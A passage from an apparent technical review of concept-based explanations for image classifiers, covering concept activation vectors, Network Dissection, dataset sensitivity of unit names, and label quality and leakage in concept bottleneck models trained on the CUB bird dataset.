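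Classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random skin images, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally large groups. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used images labelled "absent" as negatives. One likely reason is that some of the random images showed the concept, so the classifier had to treat similar images as both positive and negative. Classifiers for the other three features reached 80–90%, which Nicolson and colleagues suggest may be because those features are visually simpler.

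With "absent" negatives, accuracy was better, but the CAVs for some opposite concepts were more similar than expected. The CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11, while the CAV for the regular structures had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Several other pairs of opposites were also among the most similar. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the opposites shared a set of negatives.

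Suppose one activation measures whether a mole has streaks and another measures how regular they are. Moles with regular streaks lie at (1, 0.5), those with irregular streaks at (1, −0.5), and those without streaks at (0, 0). If the researcher trains a CAV for each type of streak against moles without streaks, both vectors point mainly towards "has streaks", and their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the researcher trains them against each other instead, the CAVs are (0, 1) and (0, −1), exact opposites. The label "regular streaks" covers both the presence of streaks and their regularity, and the negative examples determine which one dominates the vector.

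Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores, because the random negatives gave poor accuracy and the "absent" negatives gave vectors that did not seem to represent their labels. Even so, with either set of negatives, irregular and atypical concepts tended to favour "malignant", as a doctor would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the network relied on the same signs as a dermatologist.

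They had more confidence in the CAVs for the features unrelated to the diagnosis, but the results for these were also unclear. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the training images improved its accuracy but barely made it more even. For the ruler, the results at one layer suggested a positive influence on the diagnosis and those at another suggested a negative one, although the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point.

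### Which problems come from the concept

Elements helps separate ambiguity from other causes, because its program assigns every colour, shape and texture exactly. Disagreement between layers, dependence on position and the entanglement of "red" with "triangle" all occurred in Elements, so none of them requires an ambiguous word, and redefining "red" would not prevent them. The disagreement comes from the network's representation, since the images and labels are the same for every layer. The entanglement and the dependence on position come from the positive images, the network or both.

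The choice of negatives matters partly because the concept doesn't specify what to compare the examples with. Even if everyone agrees about which images are striped, the researcher still has to choose what to compare them with. In the melanoma experiment, low accuracy could have several causes, which would be hard to tell apart from the accuracy alone. "Irregular" is vague, and the experts may have used different cut-offs. The network may also represent streaks poorly, or the 70 concept images used for each CAV may have been too few.

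Vagueness can have little effect on a TCAV score. Suppose half of the positives are boldly striped animals at (1, 1) and half are faintly striped tabbies at (0.5, 1). Their average is (0.75, 1), and the CAV against unstriped animals at (0, 1) is (0.75, 0). This vector is shorter than the CAV without the tabbies but points the same way, so no signs change, and the score is the same whether or not annotators count the tabbies as striped. With random negatives at (0, 0), however, the CAV would be (0.75, 1), which points more towards "animal" than it would without the tabbies.

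Polysemy can cause larger errors. Let bird wings lie at (1, 0), aircraft wings at (0, 1) and random photographs at (0, 0). If half of the positives for "wing" show birds and half show aircraft, the CAV is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the score for "airliner" falls with bird wings and rises equally fast with aircraft wings, so that its gradient is (−1, 1). The directional derivative is then zero, and one would conclude from the explanation that wings do not matter for airliners. If 60% of the positives showed aircraft, the derivative would be 0.2 and the TCAV score would rise to 1. Separate CAVs for the two senses would avoid this problem.

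### Checking a CAV before using it

Nicolson and colleagues do not think that researchers should give up CAVs. They recommend several checks:

- Create CAVs for several layers instead of relying on one.
- Check whether related concepts have the relationships one would expect, and remember that a high TCAV score may come from an entangled concept.
- Plot the spatial norms to see whether the CAV depends on position.

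They reviewed earlier work with CAVs and listed nine papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement. The main weakness of this check is that the researcher has to think of the other concept. Someone who had a CAV for "red" but never created one for "triangle" would have nothing to compare it with. De Santis and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require naming other concepts. They display where in an image the network's activations match the CAV, so a researcher can see, for example, whether a CAV for "striped" responds to the stripes or to the whole animal.

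The right negative examples depend on what the explanation is for, so none of these checks determines them. A researcher who wants to know whether stripes help a network tell zebras from horses should use unstriped animals as negatives. The explanation should then state the comparison, for instance by calling the concept "striped, compared with plain animals".

### Regions instead of directions

A CAV also assumes that an image shows more of a concept the further it lies in one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, since the network has learned to separate classes and not concepts. They give the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose that the four animals lie at the corners of a square:

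| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Cow | Zebra |
| Bottom | Tiger | Lion |

Suppose a network represents four kinds of animal as the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners and the two plain ones at the others. The network can classify all four, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the other three. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The mean of each pair lies at the centre of the square, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction for "striped". This problem can arise even when everyone agrees which animals are striped, because it comes from the network's representation rather than the meaning of the word.

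Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which can have several separate parts. For an activation point h, they measure whether it is closer to the positive examples p₁, …, p_N or the negative examples n₁, …, n_N:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ),

where κ is a number that increases as two points get closer. This resembles exemplar theory, with labelled images in place of remembered cases. To save computation, the researchers do not use ρ itself to draw the region. They fit a classifier with a curved boundary, which needs only some of the examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

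They compared TCAR with TCAV on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. For each class and concept, they measured how well the score matched the proportion of the class's examples that had the concept according to human labels. The correlations were:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings, while TCAR generally gave more sensible associations. But the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how common a concept is within a class, while TCAV estimates how the class score responds to the concept. If every zebra photograph contained grass, "grassy" could have a TCAR score of 1 for zebras even if the network ignored the grass. Crabbé and van der Schaar also chose concepts that they could match unambiguously to the classes, so the experiment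 does not show how well regions work for ambiguous ones.

Vagueness may be more of a problem for regions than for directions. Moving the cut-off for "striped" may not change a CAV's direction, but it moves the edge of a region, which could change whether any tabby near the edge counts towards the TCAR score. The negative examples still matter, because they help determine where the edge lies.

Tang and colleagues fitted regions without negative examples. Each region, called a capsule, contains all points within a certain angle of the average positive direction and within a certain range of distances from the origin. They set both limits just wide enough to include all 50 positive images used for fitting. Across all concepts and models they tested, including concepts in text, the capsules contained an average of 94.3% of new positive examples.

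But the regions for visual concepts also contained most images without the concept. Tang and colleagues took equal numbers of images with and without each concept and measured what share of those inside the region had the concept. For 1,000 visual concepts, this share averaged between 50.3% and 55.1%, depending on the model and the part of it they tested, where 50% would mean no separation. These figures imply that roughly 77% to 93% of the images without the concept also fell inside the region. A single unusual positive can widen a region considerably, so tighter limits might work better. But someone would have to decide which images to exclude, just as a researcher does when choosing negatives for a CAV.

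## How explanations change with the labelled dataset

A network's explanations often change a great deal when a researcher swaps one set of labelled images for another, even though the network stays the same. They should change much less than they would if the network were retrained. Ambiguous concept labels are one possible reason for the large changes. The effect is easiest to follow in Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method for naming units, because one can do the calculation by hand.

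### How Network Dissection names a unit

The method runs every image in a probe dataset through the network and records the unit's activation at each position. It then sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed. These activations form a grid that is usually much coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to the size of the annotators' outlines and estimates the values in between. Every pixel with a value above the threshold counts as active.

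For a unit k and a concept c, let M_k(x) be the active pixels in image x and L_c(x) the pixels labelled with the concept. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Both sums run over the whole dataset, except images without labels of that kind, so a unit has one score per concept. Bau and colleagues calculate this score for all 1,197 concepts in Broden. A unit counts as a detector for every concept on which it scores above 0.04, and is named after the highest-scoring one. This cut-off is lenient, because if the active and labelled regions are the same size, an overlap of 8% of each is enough.

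A unit can only be given a name that is in the dataset. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even a familiar one. In one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's names for units in the last layer tested but only 37% in the first, where Broden had too few words for simple patterns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar limit for classifiers trained on activations, which can find only concepts that someone has defined precisely enough to collect good examples of them.

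The names given to units depend on the network as well as the dataset. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which keeps all the information in the layer but spreads it differently over the units. The number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. If the names depended only on the dataset, the rotation would not have changed this number.

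The threshold depends on the images, because it is set so that every unit is active on 0.5% of the dataset, whatever the dataset shows. A unit that responds to horses will still be active somewhere in a collection without horses, and it may be named after whatever appears there.

The threshold also limits which concepts can win. Suppose that a unit is active on 0.5% of the area and that a concept covers a share q of it. Even if the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, the IoU cannot exceed

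min(q, 0.005) / max(q, 0.005),

which is above 0.04 only when q lies between 0.02% and 12.5%. A unit that responded to nothing but sky could not get the name "sky" from a dataset in which sky fills 15% of the area.

### How the labels can change the winner

Suppose a unit is active on 100 squares, mostly on mattresses and pillows. Annotators have labelled 250 squares "bed", and the unit is active on 90 of them, so the IoU for "bed" is 90 / (100 + 250 − 90), or 0.35. They have also labelled 60 squares inside the bed outlines "pillow", and the unit is active on 40 of them. The IoU for "pillow" is 40 / (100 + 60 − 40), or 0.33, which is lower, so the unit gets the name "bed".

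Other annotators might treat pillows as separate objects and leave them out of the bed's outline. The region for "bed" then shrinks to 190 squares, of which 50 are active, and its IoU falls to 50/240, or 0.21. This is lower than the IoU for "pillow", so the explanation changes from "bed" to "pillow".

Finally, suppose somebody merges "pillow" with "cushion", which adds 140 squares of sofa cushions where the unit is inactive. The merged concept scores 40/260, or 0.15, and "bed" again has the highest score.

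| Labelling | "Bed" | "Pillow" | Name of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed outline includes pillows | 0.35 | 0.33 | Bed |
| Bed outline leaves out pillows | 0.21 | 0.33 | Pillow |
| As above, with cushions merged into "pillow" | 0.21 | 0.15 | Bed |

The unit behaves identically in all three rows, and none of the labellings contains a mistake. A reader who sees only the highest-scoring name cannot tell how close the other names' scores were.

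### One scene classifier and two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) carried out what they believe was the first study of how the probe dataset affects these explanations. They explained one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both have labels for objects and parts.

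They began with a simple method that predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concept labels. The concepts with the largest weights depended heavily on the dataset:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20K | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
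| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

They then applied Network Dissection, and 123 units got a name from both datasets. Of these, 60 had very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and another was named "tent" and "bus", respectively. Other pairs of names were much closer, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

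The exact count depends on which concepts one considers very different. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but their list of 69 mismatches includes the pair "sea" and "boat", which seem about as closely related.

The TCAV experiment used CAVs for 32 fairly common concepts, learned separately from each dataset. Each CAV was checked by its AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The average AUC was 92.0% for ADE20K and 88.1% for Pascal, so the CAVs separated their concepts well. Yet the two CAVs for the same word were, on average, almost at right angles. The paper's text gives their average cosine similarity as 0.078, which matches the median of the 32 listed values, while its table gives 0.087, which matches the mean.

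"Ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock" the lowest, at −0.024. For comparison, random directions in a layer of 512 units have an average similarity of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. Many of the pairs were therefore hardly more alike than random directions.

### Concepts that are hard for models and people

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the concepts are simpler than the classes they explain. If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a network trained on everyday photographs.

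They measured success by average precision. One ranks all the images by their concept score, notes at each correct image what share of the images so far are correct, and averages these shares. They normalised the results as if every concept and class were equally common. The medians were:

| Data | Concepts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird concepts and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

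In explanations of ten scene classes, the five most important concepts always included at least one that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, with scores from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

These low figures are compatible with the high AUCs, and not only because the 32 concepts were common ones. For example, a classifier might detect 80% of beds and give a false alarm on 10% of other images. If one image in 365 has a bed, the classifier would average 0.8 correct detections and 36.4 false alarms per 365 images, so only about 2% of its detections would be correct.

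The comparison also favours the classes because their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on activations learned for another purpose. Using a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but that network was not trained to recognise the concepts either. Ambiguity may have lowered the concept scores, since no model can do well if annotators call similar ground "grass" in one photograph and "field" in the next. Small objects, scarce examples and missing labels would also lower them, and the medians do not show how much each cause contributed.

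People also had difficulty with the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers. Most saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The page used their ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the workers then guessed which scene the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene and no concepts.

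| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct scene | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the network predicted the scene that scored highest based on a person's ticks. Results varied so much between people that the small advantage over examples means little. Of the same people, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64.

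The researchers chose photographs for which the dataset's labels always led to the right scene. Even with eight concepts, people's ticks led to the wrong scene about 35% of the time. Readers and annotators therefore disagreed often enough to spoil many explanations, but the study does not establish why. People may have overlooked an object such as a lamp, or ticked carelessly. The list of 32 also included "earth" and "trade name", and a person may reasonably be unsure what these cover. The drop from 71.7% to 56.8% also does not show that more concepts mean more ambiguity, because a longer list is more tiring and contains different words.

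### What else could explain the differences

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference between ADE20K and Pascal not to ambiguity but, tentatively, to the datasets containing different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. This could explain why "dog" matters for cornfields only with Pascal. It could also change which concept Network Dissection assigns to a unit, since the method cannot choose a concept that covers too little of the area. However, the two CAVs for "chair" had a similarity of only 0.034, even though chairs are about equally common in both datasets (16.7% in ADE20K and 13.5% in Pascal).

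The photographs also differ in style. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. To see how much this matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. This test uses no concept labels, so ambiguous words cannot have caused the shortfall.

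A greater mismatch between the training images and the labelled images can produce absurd explanations, even when the meaning of each concept is clear. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, explained a network trained only on birds with the everyday scenes in ADE20K. "Pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, were among the best-matching concepts for the network's strongest activations. People rated the relevance of such explanations at 1.51 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for explanations based on bird photographs and bird concepts.

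Some units may respond to several things, and each dataset may reveal a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by checking whether both names passed the 0.04 cut-off within the same dataset. Only 7 of the 69 units did. One of them scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" in ADE20K, but scored higher for "curtain" in Pascal.

This check probably misses some cases because the datasets use different words. For 13 of the 69 units, the Pascal name was "bus" or "airplane", and that name scored zero in ADE20K. But ADE20K seems to use the labels "autobus" and "plane" instead. A unit may therefore score zero for "bus" only because ADE20K has no such label, even if the unit responds strongly to buses in ADE20K's photographs.

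The CAVs may also have low similarity because many directions can separate the same images. Suppose that two activations average (1, 1) for photographs with beds and (0, 0) for those without. If the second activation also varies a lot for unrelated reasons in ADE20K, a classifier will rely on the first and produce the CAV (1, 0). If the first activation varies in this way in Pascal, the CAV will be (0, 1). Both CAVs can separate the photographs well, but their cosine similarity is zero, even though all the annotators mean the same thing by "bed".

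Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report the similarity between CAVs learned from two halves of the same dataset, which would be a useful benchmark. *FastCAV* (2025) makes a related comparison by recalculating each concept's CAV with different random negatives and measuring how similar the results are. This similarity depends partly on the training method, so a low similarity between CAVs from two datasets is hard to interpret without knowing how similar CAVs from the same method are within one dataset.

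There is now a benchmark of this kind for unit names. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random samples from a single probe dataset, allowing repeats, and ran Network Dissection on each. They recorded how often each unit got its most common name:

| Network | Average frequency of the most common name | Average number of names needed to cover 90% of runs |
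|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

If a unit gets its most common name 79.2% of the time, two independent samples will both give it that name about 63% of the time (0.792²). Up to about 37% of ResNet-50's unit names could therefore differ between two samples of the same dataset. Between ADE20K and Pascal, 49% or 56% of the names differed, depending on the count used. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and Yan and colleagues count every change of name, including minor ones. Still, chance alone could account for a good part of the difference between the datasets.

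The names given to a unit under different datasets are the best clue to the role of ambiguity. If annotators draw the boundary of a concept differently, the unit's name should change to a neighbouring concept, as from "bed" to "pillow" or "car" to "truck". Ambiguity does not explain a change from "pool table" to "horse", so the most striking results are the weakest evidence for it. Pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant" are more promising, although the two names may differ only in level of detail.

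### How to isolate ambiguity

A fair test would keep the network, the images and the method fixed and change only the labels. Several careful annotators would each label the same large set of images twice, some months apart, and a researcher would name the network's units separately from each set of labels. If the names differ more between annotators than between one annotator's two sets, lasting differences in how people use words are probably part of the reason.

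The test would also need a comparison in which labels are changed at random, as many times as people really disagree, to show whether it matters where people disagree or only how often. Annotators could also follow two explicit rules for the same word, such as including pillows as part of a bed or excluding them. If a written rule makes the names agree, the earlier disagreement came from the ambiguity of the word. Zhou and colleagues' repeat labelling of ADE20K covers far too few images for this test.

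No published study seems to have run an experiment of this kind or directly repeated the comparison between ADE20K and Pascal. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists sensitivity to the choice of dataset as a known problem of CAVs, but relies on earlier work for the claim. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed names for 32 of 64 units using one dataset, and for 19 units using ADE20K. The networks also differed, so the dataset may not explain the difference.

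*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes a test that changes only the labels. It adds positive labels to random images until a concept has about twice as many, then checks whether the score for a matching unit falls. For a unit that matched the original labels perfectly, the IoU would drop from 1 to 0.5. This is a good way to compare scoring methods, but real disagreements about labels concentrate on borderline images rather than random ones, and the unit's activation may be borderline on those images too.

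La Rosa and Gilpin come closest to the ideal test. They explained a scene-trained ResNet18 twice, using the same ADE20K photographs and list of concepts, once with human outlines and once with outlines from a segmentation model, a program that marks the regions matching a given word. Each explanation combines up to three concepts, such as "cat and white", and covers one of five ranges of activation. From the weakest activations to the strongest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels.

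The high agreement for weak activations means little, because these activations often match no concept and get much the same default explanation. For the strongest activations, almost half of the labels differed, but the average IoU was similar (0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the program's outlines), so a researcher could not choose between the explanations by IoU alone.

Some of the differences were mistakes by the program, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Others came from closely related words, such as a unit labelled "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute about a quarter of the mismatches to inconsistent levels of detail. They include in this group both pairs with a vague boundary, such as "mountain" and "hill", and clearly distinct pairs, such as "traffic light" and "road". The other mismatches involved concepts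 that appeared together less consistently or hardly at all. The share due to related words may be higher, because their dictionary of word meanings did not connect some near-synonyms, such as "cushion" and "pillow". Replacing the program with a second group of human annotators would remove its recognition errors from the comparison.

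## Concept bottleneck models and the bird attributes they learn from

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns from concept labels during training, so the annotators' decisions shape the model itself and not only its explanation. In the design that Koh and colleagues proposed, a neural network g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and a class predictor f turns that list into a class:

predicted class = f(g(x)).

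For birds, f computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, using a separate set of weights for each, and predicts the species with the highest total. The total for "cardinal" might rise with "has a red breast" and fall with "has a long bill". Since f never receives the image, a person can in principle follow the prediction from the scores and the weights.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

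- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, while f learns to predict the species from the human labels. The stages first work together after training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including their mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the search for class accuracy reshape the concept scores.

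| Training | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 82.5% | – |

The joint model came closest to the ordinary network's accuracy, but it was the only one of the three that did not improve when Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting its concept scores. They suspect that their correction method was partly responsible. The sequential and joint models pass on raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no particular score corresponds to "yes", and the researchers substituted a value near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its species accuracy fell to 77.6%. In a joint model for knee x-rays with a very small λ, substituting true concept values slightly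 increased the error because the model's scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything that the concept list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two lists of numbers, called embeddings. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

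c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If the model gives "has a red breast" a probability p of 0.1 but a birdwatcher can see that the breast is red, she can set p to 1, and the model then uses c⁺ alone instead of the mixture. Training prepares the model for such corrections by randomly replacing some probabilities with the correct labels.

The network computes both embeddings separately for each image, so the class predictor can receive different numbers for two birds with the same probability for "has a red breast". In a common setting, with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per embedding, the predictor receives 1,792 numbers while the reader sees 112 probabilities.

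### The bird dataset

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, 72 of which used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one online worker answered yes or no to 312 attributes, such as a particular wing colour or beak shape, and rated their certainty in each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). The dataset also marks the positions of 15 body parts.

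The workers were not bird experts, and some attributes are very similar. Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, they used the majority answer for each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave it to all of them. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

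The vote replaces image-level labels with class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. This removes many careless answers, but it also removes real differences between birds. Male northern cardinals are bright red, and females are mostly brown. Here is an invented example with 60 photographs of a species and one colour answer for each:

| What the 60 photographs show | Answers | Label copied to all 60 |
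|---|---|---|
| 36 red males and 24 brown females | 36 "red", 24 "brown" | Red, not brown |
| 30 red males and 30 brown females | 30 "red", 30 "brown" | Neither red nor brown |
| 60 birds of the same reddish brown | 30 "red", 30 "rufous" | Neither red nor rufous |

In the top row, every annotator answers correctly, yet all 24 females end up with two false labels. In the middle row, no colour has more than half of the answers, so the species is labelled as having neither colour. The bottom row has the same kind of result even though the birds are all alike, because the annotators divide a vague range of colours in different places.

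Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions due to sex, age and hidden body parts, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. They also used the same labels as the "true" answers when they simulated an expert correcting the model. With the labels in the top row, the simulated expert would wrongly tell the model that a female cardinal is red. The researchers did not correct parts that were out of sight, and they call the results optimistic.

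### How well the labels describe the photographs

In the October 2026 preprint *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the original answers for each photograph. The labels and answers agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. When the researchers kept only the answers with the highest certainty, about 55% of the pairs remained and agreement rose to about 84%.

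In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the annotator had marked a concept as present but the class-level label was "absent", as expected if the vote often overrules a minority, such as the brown cardinals. In the remaining conflicts, the species normally has the concept but the annotator did not record it, often because the part was hidden. Saralajew and colleagues also found plain errors, including a photograph that shows only a bird's head but has labels for its body and tail.

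They conclude from the small rise to 84% that uncertain answers are not the main cause of the mismatch. This seems right, but it does not rule out ambiguity. A worker who calls a belly rufous may be as certain as one who calls the same belly red, so a certainty filter would keep both answers.

CBMs reach a concept accuracy of about 97%. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model that followed the visible evidence would match only about 82% of the class-level labels, so a model that scores well above this must be recognising the species and assigning its usual attributes. A model that always recognised the species could score 100% without checking any of the attributes in the image.

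This argument probably overstates the gap, because the annotators' answers contain errors of their own. Suppose that the class-level label truly fits 90% of the pairs and annotators make random errors on 10%. The two sets of labels then agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the pairs, although a model that saw every bird perfectly would match 90% of the class-level labels. Results from the same preprint fit this explanation. CBMs trained on image-level labels matched those labels 80% of the time and the class-level labels 84% of the time, as if training had averaged out some of the noise. But these models could also have learned to recognise species. Either way, 97% is more than the visible evidence seems able to support.

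Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts identify a species without the image, by giving several types of classifier only the annotators' yes-or-no answers for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, named the correct species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Common CBMs and concept embedding models exceed 70% accuracy.

This result seems to conflict with Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who describe the 112 concepts as a complete description of the bird task, but the two use different labels. After the vote, each species has its own list of concepts, so a classifier could look up the species in a table using that list. The labels for individual photographs don't match species as neatly.

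The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point, not a limit. If some annotators write "red" and others "rufous", the classifier cannot rely on either word, even though the photographs may show a consistent difference between species. Yes-or-no answers also discard degree, so a model that uses a beak's exact curvature may legitimately do better than a classifier given only the label "curved". The difference between 37.5% and 70% therefore needs an explanation, but it doesn't measure cheating.

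### Leakage

One possible explanation is leakage, in which concept scores or internal representations carry class information that the named concepts do not express. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, but the model scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other because their backgrounds differ. A reader would take both scores to mean a curved beak, but the class predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart.

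*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the class. It reported that a CBM with continuous scores still classified the examples accurately. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should have. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues had already found leakage in continuous scores in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They also showed that making the scores uncorrelated does not prevent leakage, because one score can still contain information about several concepts, and warned that yes-or-no scores might leak too.

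Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed rounding the concept scores and adding a side channel, a separate route from the image to the class predictor. The side channel is meant to carry information that the concepts miss, so that less of it is encoded in the concept scores. However, someone reading the concept scores still cannot see what passes through the side channel.

Leakage has a more formal definition based on mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let c be a concept's label, ĉ the model's representation of the concept, and y the class. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, class information leaks when

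I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y),

which means that the representation reveals more about the class than the label does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed measures of this and of leakage between concepts, and found both in concept embedding models.

For a vague concept, this definition can classify a score as leakage even when the score reflects only the concept. For example, annotators might answer "yes" to "red belly" for both a scarlet species and a rufous one, while a model scores them 0.95 and 0.6 because the scarlet belly is redder. The scores distinguish the two species and the labels do not, so the inequality holds, even though the extra information is about redness. A measure based on yes-or-no labels cannot distinguish this case from the case of the beaks with different backgrounds.

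Saralajew and colleagues looked for leakage by trying to reconstruct each model's predictions from what a reader can see. They fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores alone, and another to the scores rounded to yes or no:

| Model and training labels | Model's own species accuracy | From concept scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
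| Concept embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model loses 7 or 15 percentage points of accuracy when the classifier uses only its visible scores. A classifier fitted to its internal embeddings recovered almost all of this accuracy, so the embeddings contained the missing information and the fitting method did not cause the loss. The smaller losses for the CBM are harder to interpret. Its class predictor gets information about the image only through the concept scores, and Saralajew and colleagues note that it was trained together with the rest of the network, while their classifier was trained afterwards on the finished scores.

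With class-level labels, rounding the scores hardly matters. Rounding removes differences such as 0.91 against 0.97, but a list of 112 yes-or-no answers can still encode the species. The researchers compared each rounded list from the concept embedding model with the 200 class-level lists. The closest list belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time and differed from the model's answers on only four concepts on average. Rounded scores therefore don't prove that the model's answers are based on the bird parts they describe.

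In some designs, the concept names hardly affect accuracy at all. Several recent CBMs start with a list of image features z, multiply it by a matrix W_c to get concept scores, and multiply those by another matrix W_f to get class scores. The result is

W_f W_c z = W z,

which is a single multiplication. If there are at least as many independent concept scores as features, W_f can undo whatever W_c did. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in such models with random strings of letters, and accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object still exceeded 85%. They restored the influence of the concepts by adding a non-linear step before the concept scores.

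### Where the model finds its evidence

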